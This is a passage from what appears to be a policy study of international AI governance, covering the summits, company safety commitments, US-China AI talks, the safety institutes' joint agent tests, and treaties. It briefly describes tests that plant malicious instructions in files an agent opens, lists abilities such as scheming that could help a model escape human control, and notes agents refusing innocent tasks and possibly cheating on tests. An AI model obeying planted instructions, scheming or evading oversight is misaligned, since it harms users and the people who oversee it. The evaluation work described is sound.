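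This arrangement gives the writers more independence than the drafters of a summit communiqué have, since one government can remove a sentence it dislikes from a communiqué. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change falls between the two, because its member governments approve the main summaries line by line. Although no treaty supports it, the mandate comes close to delegation under Bradley and Kelley's broad definition, which includes authority to advise or do research.

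The writers have used that freedom to discuss dangers that the later declarations mostly left out. They reported, for example, that some experts think a loss of human control over AI could lead to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", while others consider such scenarios unlikely or remote. They also listed abilities that could help a model escape human control, including scheming, offensive hacking, AI research and awareness of its own situation.

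The report's effects are harder to show. Scholefield and colleagues rely on it for definitions and evidence when they compare treaty proposals, and governments can do the same. A common account of the evidence may narrow disagreements about facts, but it does not oblige anyone to act, and governments that agreed on the facts would still disagree about how much risk to accept. The report's future depends on whether Britain or another government keeps paying for the staff.

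### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, although China was not among the governments behind the leaders' declaration. The companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming, and to protect model weights from theft.

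Each company also promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or release the model. Unlike the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments require each company to define its own limit, so outsiders can compare its conduct with that limit. But a company can choose a lenient limit, and no government has to approve it.

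The deadline passed on 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. ITU reports the results of the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which civil society groups released afterwards.

| Result after the February 2025 deadline | Companies | Share of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met the commitments | 6 | 38% |
| Partly met them | 4 | 25% |
| Fell short | 6 | 38% |

ITU does not give the criteria that separated full from partial compliance in these totals, so that split is less certain than the finding that a large minority of companies missed a deadline they had accepted nine months earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a simpler method and counted the companies with published safety policies, finding 12 in 2025. Two of these, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original 16, which leaves ten from Seoul. That matches the number listed in the tracker as at least partially compliant,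 and suggests that few of the late companies had caught up by then.

Both counts mostly measure what companies published. It is much harder to tell whether a company stays below its own thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's warning that tests cannot yet serve as a "certification" that a system is safe, and note that rewording a prompt can significantly change the result. They also cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. For instance, a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Companies therefore have scientific reasons to disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold, and also some room to interpret doubtful results in their own favour.

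No one was responsible for pursuing the companies that missed the deadline. Britain and South Korea had announced the commitments, but France was running the next summit and had other priorities. The tracker could show which companies were late, but it carried no power to demand documents from them. A standing secretariat could at least have written to each late company and reported to the next meeting, as the OECD does for the Hiroshima reports. To inspect the tests themselves, it would also have needed legal powers.

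### What the loose form allowed and what it cost

The British government could invite China to the Bletchley summit in 2023 without first getting it admitted to an organization. A formal body would have had to settle China's status first. China could attend without accepting rules or inspections, and the other governments could still discuss testing without China. Relations between the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, were so poor that a treaty negotiation requiring both might not have begun for years.

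The same looseness helped the series survive the American refusal in Paris. No government had to leave, and the United States took part again in New Delhi. Changing hosts also made the summits more useful to countries that do not build frontier models. Many of these countries worry more about being left out of the technology than about its most extreme dangers, and India gave their concerns more prominence than Britain had.

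The drawback was that nobody was responsible for finishing work left over from earlier summits. Ministers in Seoul had agreed to develop thresholds for severe risks, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration set any. The growth from 28 endorsing countries at Bletchley to 86 at New Delhi is therefore a poor measure of progress on safety, since the later texts were less demanding.

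A host's priorities matter in the G7 and the G20 too, but members there can object when the chair drops something they agreed together. At an AI summit, a guest who objects can refuse to sign or stay away. Britain refused to sign in Paris partly because it wanted more on security, but its refusal did not bring security back the following year. The safety report survived these changes much better than the thresholds did because it had a chair and staff whose work did not depend on the next host.

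### Talks between the United States and China

The summits have brought American and Chinese officials together, but the two governments now deal with the most sensitive questions directly. They held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing finds it remarkable that more than two years passed without another. Unofficial meetings filled some of the gap. ITU describes recurring talks among American and Chinese experts, organized by institutions such as Tsinghua and Brookings, in which participants used simulations to work through sensitive scenarios.

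President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to restart government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The first round took place in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said that both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), still used "artificial intelligence".

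The incident channel is meant to work like a hotline. If an American model seriously damaged Chinese computers, for example, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. That is useful, but the two governments have left much of the design open. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) added that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

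A hotline also depends on what each side chooses to report. A government has good reason to warn the other about an accident that might look like an attack, but little reason to report one that would reveal a secret programme or a broken promise. A hotline can therefore reduce misunderstandings, but it cannot replace inspection if the two countries ever agree to limit what they develop.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the dialogue to go further. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri makes a similar case in a Chinese opinion article, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). He calls the incident channel a good first step, but it works only after something has gone wrong, so he thinks the two governments should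 next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping the technology under human control. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go beyond the understanding that Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

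Its scope is uncertain, however. Bessent spoke once of "any military decisions" and another time of "major" military action. The second version could let a drone choose its own targets during a small operation. Neither side can easily see how the other's commanders use AI, so a vague promise would be very hard to check.

The two governments had planned another round of the dialogue for November. Abiri's article of 24 November still described it as due that month, and it is unclear whether it took place. The wider relationship remains competitive. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

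However regular these talks become, they will not be an IIGO, because the definition requires at least three states. The two-state format lets Washington and Beijing discuss military AI privately, without waiting for a summit host to put it on the agenda. But it excludes other countries, even though an accident or an arms race would affect them too, and the talks depend heavily on two leaders, either of whom can end them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

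## The international network of AI safety and security institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the Seoul summit and has lasted better than most of the summits' other work on safety. At Seoul in May 2024, governments said they wanted their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models, to work together. Six months later, institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission launched the network in San Francisco. The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

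### Founding text, meetings and the new name

The founding text is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), dated 21 November. It describes the members as "technical organisations" and the network as a forum for their expertise. The members plan to research the risks of advanced AI, develop common ways of testing models, share approaches to interpreting the results, and help countries at every level of development take part. They qualify almost all of these plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so an institute can withhold a test result without breaking a commitment.

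The network usually meets alongside a larger event, which makes it easier to include researchers and companies. Members met in San Diego in December 2025 during NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, and in Seoul in July 2026 during another such conference. They also planned a meeting at the New Delhi summit. Britain became Network Coordinator in December 2025.

The new name dates from the San Diego meeting. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says it reflects the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of testing to keep pace with the technology. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

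Politics probably mattered too. By then the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one had become the AI Security Institute. CAISI is part of NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency. In the network, CAISI seeks technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). A government with those aims could support a network for measurement more easily than one for safety.

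### Three joint tests

The network's most substantial work has been three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three existing tests, one of them in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | Singapore, United Kingdom, Japan, Australia |
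| July 2025 | Unnamed models, both open and closed | Agents' handling of fraud and private data in nine languages; hacking skills | Singapore, United Kingdom, France, South Korea, Australia, EU AI Office |

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined the published reports of all three exercises and found no later exercise (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). Some members have continued testing in smaller groups. Singapore and South Korea, for example, tested how AI agents handle sensitive data in 12 routine office tasks (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

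### The 2025 test of AI agents

The third exercise is the largest so far. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise's main purpose was to learn how to test agents, and that the scores were secondary. Singapore led the part on fraud and private data, and Britain led the part on hacking.

For Singapore's part of the exercise, the institutes assembled 156 tasks, mostly from published test sets. Some required the agent to do something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file that the agent would open. A few contained a trap, such as a password in one of the tweets the agent was supposed to post. The agents used simulated tools, so nobody was harmed when they completed a harmful task.

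The institutes then translated the tasks and tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tools were harder to translate than the tasks. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent could not find the person and failed the test because of the translation error.

Singapore ran two agents through every task, one based on a larger closed model and the other on a smaller open one. Two other AI models graded each run pass or fail. Reviewers at the institutes graded the same runs, and the organizers kept the models' grades on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the reviewers.

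| | Range across languages |
|---|---|
| Larger agent: tasks passed | 33–57% (average 46%) |
| Smaller agent: tasks passed | 14–35% (average 23%) |
| First AI judge: disagreed with human reviewers | 15–36% |
| Second AI judge: disagreed with human reviewers | 23–41% |

The differences between languages are less certain than they look, because the test had few tasks and was run only once. The larger agent passed 89 of the 156 tasks in English and 74 in Farsi, a gap of almost ten percentage points, but each score has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

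A low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is dangerous. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not carry it out, and in English about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks ended in that kind of technical failure. Canada's reviewers found that better scores in Farsi didn't mean the agents were safer. When the user's request was innocent, both agents scored better in Farsi than in English, even if someone had hidden a malicious instruction in the material. The reviewers concluded that the agents were worse at following the hidden instruction in Farsi, and they expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

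The AI judges were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, and least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The human reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance over whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

France and South Korea ran their own variations. The French institute noticed that the judges had to work out what kind of task they were grading, although the organizers already knew, and it wrote simpler instructions. The Korean institute did five runs at each of 11 values of the agent's "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models generally passed more often, with one exception that it could not explain.

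In Britain's part of the exercise, the British, Australian and EU bodies gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles. They first ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups matched, then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the small units in which models handle text), produced almost no extra successes. A higher temperature made one model worse and barely affected the other. The model that got worse is "Model E" in the detailed results but "Model F" in the summary of findings, so this result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

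Faults in the tests affected the results as much as most of the settings did. Signs of a technical fault appeared in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts at the easier puzzles and 13 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle directed the agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". This error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

The exercise mainly compares models, languages and settings, so it provides little evidence on whether two institutes would reach the same conclusion about the same model. The second exercise addressed that question more directly, because Japan and Australia repeated some of Singapore's tests with slightly different computing arrangements (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Governments will need many more repeated tests before they can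 rely on each other's results.

### The best practice document

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, which the British institute, UK AISI, described in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their aims before they start, report how uncertain their results are and consider different languages and cultures. They left five questions open, including how much evaluators should publish when their methods could help someone misuse a model.

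Members expanded the points on method into their first full guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), completed in July. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, meaning organizations other than the developer that test models for governments and businesses. It covers tests that a computer can grade, often using another AI model, and assumes the evaluator is using existing tests.

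An evaluator should first define what the test is meant to measure and why, then choose suitable tests, avoiding any that the best models have already mastered or that may have been in their training data. Models can do much better or worse depending on the wording of a question, so the network recommends trying different wordings and settings first to get a fair performance from the model.

This risks tuning the method to the particular questions, so the network recommends dividing them into three separate sets. With a test of 200 questions, an evaluator might use four to explore how the model behaves, 146 to improve the instructions and settings, and the remaining 50 only for the final score. The network describes these proportions as a rule of thumb. If the evaluator tuned and scored on the same 200 questions, the result would probably overstate how well the model could do on new ones.

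The evaluator should start with small runs, keep full records and check a sample of the AI judge's grades against human ones. The records should also show whether the model cheated, for instance by looking up the answers online, or showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. Several of these recommendations match lessons from the joint exercises.

The guidance is useful but leaves out much of what governments worry about most. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes the interpretation of results, although the founders had listed that as an area for shared approaches. Two evaluators could therefore follow every recommendation, get the same score and still disagree about whether a company should release the model.

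Members have begun to fill some of these gaps. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members' next guidance will focus particularly on agents. It also describes papers by three institutes. Singapore's institute discusses testing whole AI systems, France's suggests how to set priorities when time or money is short, and Canada's argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

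### From guidance to a standard

The network's guidance can gain force without a treaty, but only in stages. Institutes first have to agree on it and use it. Companies and evaluators may then adopt it, and customers may ask for it in contracts. A national standards body could propose it to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish technical standards for many industries. Finally, a law could require the standard, or a regulator could accept compliance with it as evidence that a company has met a legal duty.

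| Stage | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Institutes agree on a text | Points of agreement in February 2026, full guidance in July 2026 |
| National institutes use it | The guidance draws on methods that the American, British and Singaporean bodies had already published |
| Companies and evaluators adopt it | The network's documents name no adopter |
| ISO or IEC turns it into a standard | UK AISI mentions standards bodies only as partners for future coordination |
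| A law refers to it | The guidance cites an EU code of practice, which came out a year earlier |

Only the first stage is clearly complete. There is some evidence for the second, but it mostly shows that national methods shaped the common text, not yet that the text has changed what institutes do. The later stages usually take years, and the guidance is only five months old.

National institutes have the most influence early in the writing of the network's guidance, especially if they bring a draft. The guidance builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the American agency had released for public comment. NIST noted in February that the network's points of agreement reflected many of CAISI's efforts. A member without a draft can comment on the text but has less influence over what it covers.

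The network's guidance could become connected to the law through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's chapter on safety and security requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible and to give results that hold outside the test. The guidance explains how to meet parts of that requirement, so an evaluator working for a company that follows the code has a practical reason to use it. The guidance would remain optional in the United States, because CAISI is instructed to help industry develop voluntary standards.

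Taking the guidance to ISO would also give more countries a say in it. China and India are outside the network, but their national standards bodies belong to ISO and can vote there. Reaching agreement would take longer and the text might become weaker, but more countries would have a reason to accept it.

### Why it is a transgovernmental network

The network meets two of the three criteria for an informal intergovernmental organization (IIGO). Its members have stated an open-ended purpose without a treaty. They also hold repeated meetings and have no permanent secretariat, since Britain coordinates the network.

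Nine countries and the EU are represented in the network by technical institutes and offices, most of which cannot commit their governments to a policy. The network therefore fails the membership test in Vabulas and Snidal's definition of an informal intergovernmental organization and counts as a transgovernmental network instead. Roger and Rowan's broader definition, which allows agencies as members, would include it. The narrower definition is more informative here because the members' lack of political authority explains much of what the network can and cannot do.

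The network of AI safety and security institutes has limited reach. Its members can agree on how to test a model without asking their ministers to decide who should have to test one, but they cannot promise that any government will require tests, pay for them or act on a bad result. Unlike many officials on the Basel Committee, most institutes cannot turn their agreements into binding rules at home.

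The network's lack of authority also seems to have helped it survive changes of government. A week after the launch, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) already reported concern about the American institute's future. The United States had helped lead the first joint test, but Adan and colleagues record only that it commented on the second and mention no role for it in the third. By December 2025 it was active again and hosted the San Diego meeting. The other institutes had carried on without it, and the United States could return without first accepting any political declaration.

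The members' shared purpose changed more than the membership did. A new government can give its institute a new name and instructions, and the other members have no agreed mandate to hold it to. The American institute still works on measurement, but its government now describes that work mainly as a way to promote innovation and national interests. An informal network can keep experts in contact through a political change, but it cannot stop governments from changing what those experts work on.

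### Access, capacity and the absence of China

The network has no right of its own to examine a model. The models it named in the first two exercises were all open-weight, meaning their developers had published the weights. To test a closed model before release, an institute needs the developer's consent or authority under its own country's law. Hersey reported that the American and British institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model, but that Britain seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to submit models for testing.

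Key AI companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). This could make the institutes' work much more useful, but a company that grants access voluntarily can usually set the conditions. An international body with inspection powers could require developers to provide access to models they would rather withhold.

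Members also differ greatly in what they can do. Adan and colleagues compared members' roles in the three exercises. Singapore and Britain led and ran tests in all three, while the reports record no case of Canada or Kenya running a model. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and set the grading rules. The AI judges' grading was among its least reliable in Kiswahili, the language Kenya's reviewers knew best.

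Adan and colleagues call this a control gap, because Kenya contributed to the tests without gaining the means to repeat them. Their evidence comes from published reports, which may leave out some of the smaller members' work, and they acknowledge that Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles. Canada's position also shows that national wealth does not fully explain the pattern. Still, their proposal that each participant should receive direct access to the models and lead part of the work is good, because it would let more members check results themselves.

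Some of the differences come from how governments have set up their institutes. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists five outside research groups that supplied expertise for the second exercise. Members' legal powers also vary, so they can use the same test and have very different options if a model fails it. The EU AI Office is part of the Commission, which enforces the EU's AI law, while CAISI works through voluntary standards.

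China's absence is the most serious gap in membership. The institutes can download and test a Chinese model whose weights are public, but they have no agreed way to learn about one that a Chinese company has not released. Chinese evaluators also do not help decide what counts as a sound test, so the Chinese government has little reason to trust the network's results on Chinese or American models.

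The group has reasons to stay small. Members share methods for testing AI models' hacking skills, which some would not want to show a rival. The American aim of countering "authoritarian influence" would also make a Chinese application difficult, although NIST does not name China. But much of the published guidance, such as how to divide test questions or check an AI judge, is not sensitive, and the American and Chinese governments could discuss it in their own AI talks.

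## Treaties and bodies with delegated powers for AI

The institutes in the international network can agree on how to test an AI model, but they cannot require a developer to provide one. An international body could do that only if states gave it the authority, normally in a treaty. Governments have signed two AI treaties, and researchers have proposed several that would go much further.

### Erdélyi and Goldsmith's proposal

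In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) apply the distinction between formal and informal organizations to AI. They want one intergovernmental body to lead international work on AI policy, and suggest calling it the International Artificial Intelligence Organization. To decide how formal it should be, they combine Vabulas and Snidal's tradeoffs with research on binding and non-binding law, and work through six choices.

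Erdélyi and Goldsmith argue that states tend to prefer binding rules when violations are hard to detect and when they want to show they are sincere. Both conditions apply to AI, since weaker countries in particular lack the expertise to tell whether others are keeping their promises. But AI was too new in 2020 for anyone to foresee which problems it would cause, and countries disagreed deeply about the ethical questions. They therefore favour flexible cooperation until governments understand AI better.

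Erdélyi and Goldsmith give the same advice, more reluctantly, because of sovereignty costs. Military AI and some forms of data mining affect national security, so governments will not at first let an international body make decisions about them. Yet AI could also change the balance of power between countries, which gives each a strong reason to break the rules. They conclude that an organization with power to make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would suit AI better, but set it aside because governments would not agree to it.

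States are likely to guard what they know about a technology as powerful as AI, which favours an informal organization whose members choose what to share. If governments later sign a treaty on particular uses of AI, they will have to disclose more so that others can check compliance.

The other three choices, which concern cost, staff and uncertainty, also favour an informal start. Governments need time to find common ground on a fast-changing subject, and a small administration is enough while they decide who belongs and what to regulate. They will need more staff once there are binding rules to supervise and enforce.

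Erdélyi and Goldsmith recommend that the organization start as an informal intergovernmental organization. It would issue non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards, and a neutral country would host it. They say that making it fully formal, with regulatory powers and perhaps authority over disputes, might one day be the best option, but that some bodies work well because they stay informal. They class the Basel Committee as one of these, although it has a permanent secretariat.

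In 2018, Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed a new organization because they saw almost no discussion among governments about who should lead. By 2020 several bodies had taken up the subject, so they revised the proposal to let an existing one do the job. They name four candidates: the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, UNESCO's work on AI ethics, the Global Partnership on AI and a roundtable hosted in Dubai. They argue that adding another institution would be counterproductive if any of these can take on the role. They rule out the G7 and the G20 because those groups have broader agendas and, they think, should stay free to respond quickly to other problems.

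The argument for starting informally is sound, but it depended on starting early. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted the organization to influence governments before each had adopted its own policy, because politicians find it hard to withdraw a policy they have defended in public. Much of that opportunity has gone, since the European Union has passed a binding law and the United States has chosen a lighter approach. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also make any move to stronger powers depend on expertise and political consensus, but they name no date or event that should trigger it, so governments that prefer an informal body can always say it is too early.

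### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. States that join must ensure activities throughout the life of an AI system are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty has separate chapters on legal remedies, on managing risks and impacts, and on cooperation and oversight.

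The convention's strictest rules cover public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. For other private companies, a government may apply the convention's principles directly or take other suitable measures. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, records three signatories' choices. Norway declared that it would apply the principles to private companies, Ukraine declared that it would take other measures, and the European Union will rely on its AI Act. A company could therefore face different duties in Norway and Ukraine even if both governments followed the convention.

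Article 3 of the convention leaves out much of what worries people who study the most dangerous AI. It excludes national defence. Governments also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exemptions could cover a military AI programme and, for the most part, a company training a dangerous model it has not released.

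States that join will report to a Conference of the Parties, where governments discuss how the convention is working. The convention has no court to interpret it or inspectors to check the reports. On the three scales that Abbott and colleagues use, it is high on obligation but low on precision and delegation, so it legally binds the states that join but leaves them most of the authority to decide what it requires.

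The convention is not yet in force. It had 21 signatories by June 2026, when Albania signed, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel, but not China. The European Union ratified it on 15 May, and no other signatory had done so by late October.

To enter into force, the convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Once these conditions are met, three months must pass, and the convention takes effect on the first day of the following month. For example, if the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

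Only the European Union has ratified the convention, but its declaration applies the convention to all the territory that the EU treaties cover. Companies there already have to follow the AI Act, which the Union will use to carry out most of its obligations towards the private sector. The convention would change more in countries without such a law, but none of them has ratified it.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

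In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a new treaty. Resolution 79/325 (2025) sets out their terms. Both are UN bodies rather than separate organizations, so they can draw on the UN's founding treaty, budget and staff.

The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in an annual report, which does not recommend policies. Governments and others can discuss the findings at the Global Dialogue, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI.

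In July 2026 the panel published the executive summary of its first findings, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The panel promises to weigh the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. It describes the potential benefits of AI as enormous, citing health and sustainable development as examples.

The General Assembly has delegated authority to the panel only in Bradley and Kelley's broad sense. The panel's work resembles that of the International AI Safety Report, whose staff the British government supplies, but the panel answers to an assembly in which almost every country has a vote. This should make its findings easier to accept for countries that had no part in the summits. But neither the panel nor the Dialogue can require a company or a government to do anything, so their influence will depend on how governments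 use the evidence.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has moved much faster with a treaty organization of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai.

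The first signatories included ten African countries, twelve Asian countries, three Latin American countries (Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela) and three European countries (Belarus, Russia and Serbia), according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

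The organization had 38 founding members by November. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, which made China the first country to ratify it. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said China was still working to get the organization running, according to the financial news outlet Yicai (2026).

WAICO's aims include wider access to AI and its safe and ethical use, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet countries. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster's CCTV News, describes three areas of work. The organization will help developing countries build their own AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation, match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the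 UN's role in governing AI.

According to the same report, membership will not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. The founding agreement covers WAICO's structure and decision procedures, so members may give it some authority. But China is presenting it as a platform for cooperation, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it will inspect AI developers or limit what they build. WAICO should become a formal intergovernmental organization once its agreement is in force and its staff are in place, but on this evidence it will, like many others, require little of its members.

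The treaty was probably quick to conclude partly because China had a clear plan and was willing to act as host, and because the countries that joined could expect training and technology while giving up very little. The Council of Europe's signatories, by contrast, accepted legal duties towards their own citizens, and most have not ratified after two years. A treaty can therefore be concluded quickly when its terms are easy, which weakens the usual argument that governments need informality to act fast.

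Membership is a larger problem. Neither Stan nor Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) names a G7 country among the founding members. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted a neutral host to avoid political conflict, but WAICO is based in China, one of the two leading AI powers. It may serve developing countries well without ever bringing American and Chinese developers under the same rules.

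| Arrangement | Legal basis | Authority | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | States report to one another | 21 signatories; one ratification by late October; not in force |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | Experts assess evidence | First findings published in July |
| UN Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution | Governments and others discuss policy | Next session planned for New York in 2027 |
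| WAICO | Treaty | Training, technical cooperation and policy exchange | 38 founding members; China the first to ratify; still being set up |

### Certification with trade consequences

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization. It has the same name as the body Erdélyi and Goldsmith recommend but would be far more powerful. It would set minimum standards for how countries oversee civilian AI and certify the countries that meet them. It would not license individual companies, and each government would still write and enforce the rules for its own developers.

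Participating countries would enforce certification through trade restrictions. They would ban imports of goods from an uncertified country if producers had used AI anywhere in the supply chain. They could also refuse to sell that country specialized chips and other things it needs to develop AI. The organization might require a country to impose both restrictions on uncertified countries to get and keep its own certificate.

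States would therefore delegate one important decision, whether a country's oversight is good enough, and commit in advance to act on the answer. The organization could not close a border or fine a company itself, so it would depend on its members' customs officers and regulators for enforcement.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), one of the models for the proposal, also judges whole countries, but it relies heavily on banks to cut back their business with the countries it lists. Under the certification scheme, governments would impose the cost themselves, and its size would depend on how many important markets took part. Suppose a country exports $50 billion a year of goods made with AI, and its weak rules are worth $10 billion a year to its companies. If certified countries buy a tenth of those exports, banning them costs the country at most $5 billion, so it has no economic reason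 to change its rules. If they buy half, the ban could cost it $25 billion.

The scheme would work best on countries that depend on exports to its members. It would put much less pressure on the United States or China, which both have huge domestic markets, and it could fail altogether if both stayed outside. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a foreign factory had used AI from an uncertified country to design a car part. The chip controls look more practical, since relatively few companies make the most advanced chips. Because the proposal covers only civilian AI, governments could still build dangerous systems for military use.

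### Compute thresholds and inspections

Other proposals would regulate particular models. Scholefield and colleagues review those published since 2023 and find that most apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, or compute. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and may therefore be more dangerous, so the threshold identifies those that need closer examination.

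Inspectors can estimate the compute in a training run from the equipment:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds.

A hypothetical data centre has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses them at 40 per cent of capacity. It would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The table shows how long it would take to reach each threshold that Scholefield and colleagues list.

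| Proposal or law | Threshold (operations) | Time in the hypothetical data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 4 minutes |
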